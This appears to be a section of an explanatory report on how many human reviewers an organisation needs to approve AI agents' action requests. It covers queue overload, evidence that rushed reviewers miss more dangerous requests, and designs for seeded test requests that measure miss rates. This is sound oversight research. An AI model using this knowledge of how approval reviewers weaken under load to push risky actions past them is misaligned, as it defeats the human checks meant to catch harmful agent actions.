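*SARC* (2026), a proposed framework for governing AI agents, applies the shared-queue formula to requests that agents pass to people. It concludes that an organisation can't choose which actions need approval without also deciding how many reviewers to employ. When requests exceed capacity, its options include adding reviewers, blocking some kinds of action and refusing requests by default. Reid and colleagues would also slow the agents down or pause the less important ones. An organisation should choose among these options in advance, because otherwise its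 reviewers will probably spend less time on each request to keep up.

### Staff who speed up

People change how long they spend on each case in response to a queue, though queue formulas usually treat that time as fixed. Kc and Terwiesch (2009), in *The Impact of Work Load on Service Time and Patient Safety*, studied data from an American teaching hospital on about 17,000 trips moving patients around the building and on 2,740 heart and chest surgery patients.

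Patient transport staff worked about 3% faster when the load was 20% higher, but slowed down after several hours of above-average load. In the surgical unit, stays were about 20% shorter when the load was 10% higher, but became longer again when the unit had been unusually busy for the previous week.

Sustained overload was also associated with more deaths. When the unit had been ten percentage points busier than expected over the previous week, a new patient's risk of dying in hospital was about 2.2 percentage points higher. The average risk was 6.8%. The true increase could be anywhere from about 0.4 to 4 points. Load during the patient's own stay had no significant effect on deaths. Kc and Terwiesch adjusted for 19 medical risk factors, but patients could still have been sicker in busy weeks.

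A hospital stay is a poor model of a two-minute approval, since a unit can shorten stays by sending patients home early. The study is more useful as a warning to managers who judge capacity only by the queue, because if reviewers speed up whenever it grows, those managers will think they have enough staff. *Past the Point of Speeding Up*, another hospital study, found that above a certain occupancy, staff could no longer compensate by working harder, and stays became longer. It estimates that bringing in flexible staff at busy times might have saved the hospitals up to $138 million over 23 months.

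Reviewers may speed up for sensible reasons. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, a reviewer glances at each piece of AI output and checks it properly only if the chance of an error exceeds:

threshold = θ / (κK)

Here θ (theta) is the loss from delaying everyone else in the queue, κ (kappa) is how quickly checking removes errors, and K is the loss if an error gets through. When the loss from delay doubles, the risk of error that the reviewer will accept without checking also doubles. In one example, riskier output lengthens the queue and raises this threshold from about 11% to 33%, so she lets through anything with less than a one-in-three chance of containing an error. This is a theoretical result, but it suggests that telling reviewers to be more careful won't help much while they are under pressure to clear the queue.

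### Twice the requests with the same staff

Suppose the number of requests doubles to 4,800 a day and the organisation keeps its 20 reviewers. At two minutes per request, they would fall at least 1,800 requests further behind every day. If they keep up instead, their time per request halves to one minute.

On the earlier search curve, with an average search time of one minute, the share of bad cases that reviewers miss rises from 14% to 37%. If 1% of requests are dangerous, the number they miss rises more than fivefold, from 3.4 to 17.8 a day.

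That curve is only an illustration. The second minute may contribute almost nothing, either because the danger is obvious at once or because it lies in code that the reviewer can't see. The table compares the steep curve with a flat one and a mild one:

| If halving the time... | Missed per day, 20 reviewers | Missed per day, 40 reviewers | Reviewer-days per extra catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| raises misses from 14% to 37% | 17.8 | 6.7 | 1.8 |
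| raises misses from 14% to 20% | 9.6 | 6.7 | 7 |
| leaves misses at 14% | 6.7 | 6.7 | No extra catches |

Hiring 20 more people prevents 11 dangerous actions a day if the steep curve is right, but none if the flat curve is right. In the first case, the hiring is probably worth the money if those actions could destroy a production database. In the second, the organisation should spend the money on clearer prompts or an automated check instead.

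Missed errors also create work. If the same team has to repair them and each repair takes two hours, the extra misses on the steep curve would take about 29 hours a day to fix. That is the productive time of nearly six reviewers, and losing it would leave even less time to review each of the other requests. Bartolucci and Vivo argue that organisations should count this rework when they decide whether AI is saving them time.

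Instead of hiring, the organisation could send fewer requests to people. Reid and colleagues suggest letting automated rules handle low-risk actions that are easy to reverse. Automating half of the requests this way would usually save less than half of the reviewers' time, because the easy requests are usually quick. Suppose half of the 4,800 requests take one minute each and the rest take three. Automating the easy half would reduce the staff needed from 40 to 30. If a manager halved the staff to 20 because half of the requests were gone, reviewers would have only two minutes for each remaining three-minute request.

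### What to protect first

Time per case should be the first priority in the budget, because the patent study provides stronger evidence for it than there is for any other aspect of workload. A manager can protect it by setting a minimum staffing level for a given number of requests and deciding which agents to pause when staffing falls below that level. Making reviewers wait two minutes before they can click "approve" would not have the same effect, since they could spend the time looking at something else.

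The limits on scans per shift proposed in radiology are a good reason for an organisation to compare its own reviewers' errors per case on busy and quiet days. They can't be converted into a limit on the number of agent approvals.

Breaks are worth scheduling, but a manager shouldn't expect them to help reviewers catch many more dangerous actions. *Time on task and task load in visual inspection* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2023), the airport trial mentioned earlier, found no overall loss of detection from sessions of up to an hour. *Effects of time on task, breaks, and target prevalence on screener performance* (Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2019) found no difference between screeners who took breaks and those who didn't.

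Breaks may matter more when the pace is fast. Meuter and Lacherez, as reported by Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, found that screeners at another airport kept a stable detection rate when they saw few images per minute. Above 5.4 images a minute, or about 11 seconds each, the rate fell from 94% to 92% after 20 minutes and to 87% after half an hour. People who click through permission prompts may well go faster than that.

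The choice of reviewers could matter more than the schedule. In *Performance of X-ray baggage screeners in different work environments*, Latscha, Schwaninger and colleagues (2024) analysed 642,035 images with simulated threats, inspected by 1,482 screeners at a European airport. In their model, detection was only about one percentage point lower at a fairly late and busy moment than at a fairly early and quiet one. Screeners differed from one another much more, with a typical screener catching about 87% of the threats and one a standard deviation below average catching about 80%.

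The study's sessions lasted at most 25 minutes, so it can't show what happens after two hours. The researchers also had to use each screener's average pace for the whole day, which would make the effect of short rushes harder to detect. Still, an organisation could gain more by training its weakest reviewers than by moving everyone's breaks.

Reviewers also need to stay in practice, especially if software handles the easy requests and they see fewer cases. *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* cites several studies in which screeners needed recurrent training to keep their detection rates high. Reid and colleagues recommend reserving some decisions for people, so they keep the skills to judge an agent's choices. The staffing formula should include practice time. An hour of practice a week would cut each reviewer's productive time from 300 minutes a day to 288,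 so the team would need 21 people instead of 20.

### Measuring the curve with seeded cases

Turan proposes a study of real reviewers. An organisation with its own review team can run it by planting test requests and randomly varying the reviewers' workload.

Each morning, software could randomly assign each reviewer her normal queue or a lighter one. It would also randomly choose which seeded test requests she sees, so that the hard ones don't all fall on busy days. The system must intercept the seeded requests so that approving a dangerous one does no damage.

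The number of seeded cases needed depends on how small a difference matters. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two miss rates, p₁ and p₂, at the usual 5% significance level, the organisation needs roughly this many at each load:

n ≈ 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

| Miss rates to tell apart | Seeded cases at each load |
|---|---|
| 14% and 37% | 50 |
| 14% and 20% | 610 |
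| 10% and 15% | 680 |
| 10% and 12% | 3,800 |

If 2% of the 2,400 daily requests are seeded, the team will see 48 seeded requests a day. It could detect the steep curve within three days, but would need about six weeks to tell a 10% miss rate from 15%. Starting with the short test makes sense because the organisation can act immediately if the test finds a large effect. Otherwise, managers can decide whether detecting a smaller effect is worth six weeks of testing.

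Each reviewer should work with both light and heavy queues. If ten reviewers always had light queues, ten always had heavy ones, and they differed from each other as much as Latscha's screeners did, the difference between the groups would have a standard error of about 2.7 percentage points, no matter how many cases each person reviewed. That is too large to reliably detect a five-point effect, which requires a standard error below 1.8 points.

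Testing reviewers at two loads is enough to show whether time matters, but estimating where the benefit runs out takes at least three. Bartolucci and Vivo's curve resembles the search formula, except that it levels off at the share of errors that no amount of checking would find. Suppose reviewers miss 40% of seeded cases in one minute, 25% in two and 19% in three. The second minute cut misses by 15 points and the third by six, which is 40% as much. If each further minute also cuts misses by 40% as much as the one before, they will level off at 15%. More time can't reduce misses below that level, but showing reviewers the code a command will run might.

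The test should also measure false alarms, which neither airport field study could measure. An organisation can plant harmless requests that look alarming, or have a second person re-examine a sample of refusals.

### What a test costs

If a six-week test compares one minute per request with two, reviewers will spend only about 34 hours in total on the 1,360 seeded cases. Writing the cases takes longer, but different reviewers can be given the same ones. With 20 reviewers, 68 different cases would be enough if each reviewer saw every case once.

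Varying the load is more expensive. If the organisation halves the load in half of all sessions, it will need about 27 reviewers instead of 20 until the test ends. Making some sessions busier instead could save money, but hurried reviewers would then be deciding real requests. The aviation authorities allowed the trial of hour-long sessions only if the researchers monitored detection and stopped if security was at risk. An organisation testing heavier loads should follow the same rules and have a second person check what the hurried reviewers approve.

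A long-running programme of planted test requests also needs staff. The Houston Forensic Science Center, a crime laboratory, plants fake cases among the blood samples, drugs, guns and fingerprints it receives from the police. In *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (2019), Hundl, Neuman and colleagues report that the laboratory aimed for fake cases to make up 5% of its casework, or about 70 cases a month. They estimate that such a programme needs at least two full-time employees. Planting fake agent requests should take less work because they need no packaging or laboratory supplies.

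### Reviewers who spot the tests

People may be more careful when they know they are being tested. Hundl and colleagues cite a 1977 study in which laboratories made more errors of both kinds on disguised samples than on open tests. According to *Blind testing in firearms*, open tests may also make analysts in modern laboratories look more accurate than they are.

Test cases are hard to disguise. Analysts in Houston identified 51 of the 901 planted cases they completed by the end of 2018. Some were given away by handwriting too neat for a police officer, others by blood samples with consecutive case numbers. One examiner guessed correctly because a gun "smelled familiar", although she had never examined it. The laboratory gave analysts a gift card for each planted case they identified and charged them a dollar for a wrong guess, then used their reasons to improve its disguises. The reward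 also made analysts more alert to the tests, which is a drawback if the aim is to observe normal work.

Airports test baggage screeners with X-ray images into which software has inserted a threat, but these images can look unrealistic. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) asked 51 screeners to rate 600 of them. The screeners judged that about a third contained a visible flaw or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The problem affected 65% of the images of loose items in trays but only 8% of the images of bags. A test request to delete a database would look just as odd while an agent was fixing a web page's layout. Organisations can avoid this by altering genuine requests or replaying ones that nearly caused harm.

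If reviewers recognise some of the seeded test cases, the measured effect of load will be too small. For example, if they recognise one in five and refuse all of those, a true rise in misses from 14% to 37% would appear as a rise from 11% to 30%.

Seeded cases also weaken the prevalence effect by making dangerous requests more common. If 1% of requests are dangerous and the organisation adds another 2%, reviewers will see three times as many dangerous requests as before. Airports add test cases partly to keep screeners alert and give them feedback. An organisation that wants to know how many dangerous actions its reviewers normally miss should use fewer tests and accept a longer wait for the answer.

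Tests can also be too easy. In Houston, analysts completed all 901 planted cases satisfactorily. That is reassuring about the laboratory, but a team with no misses at either load would learn nothing about how workload affects accuracy. Some of the seeded requests should be hard enough that a careful reviewer with plenty of time misses a few of them.
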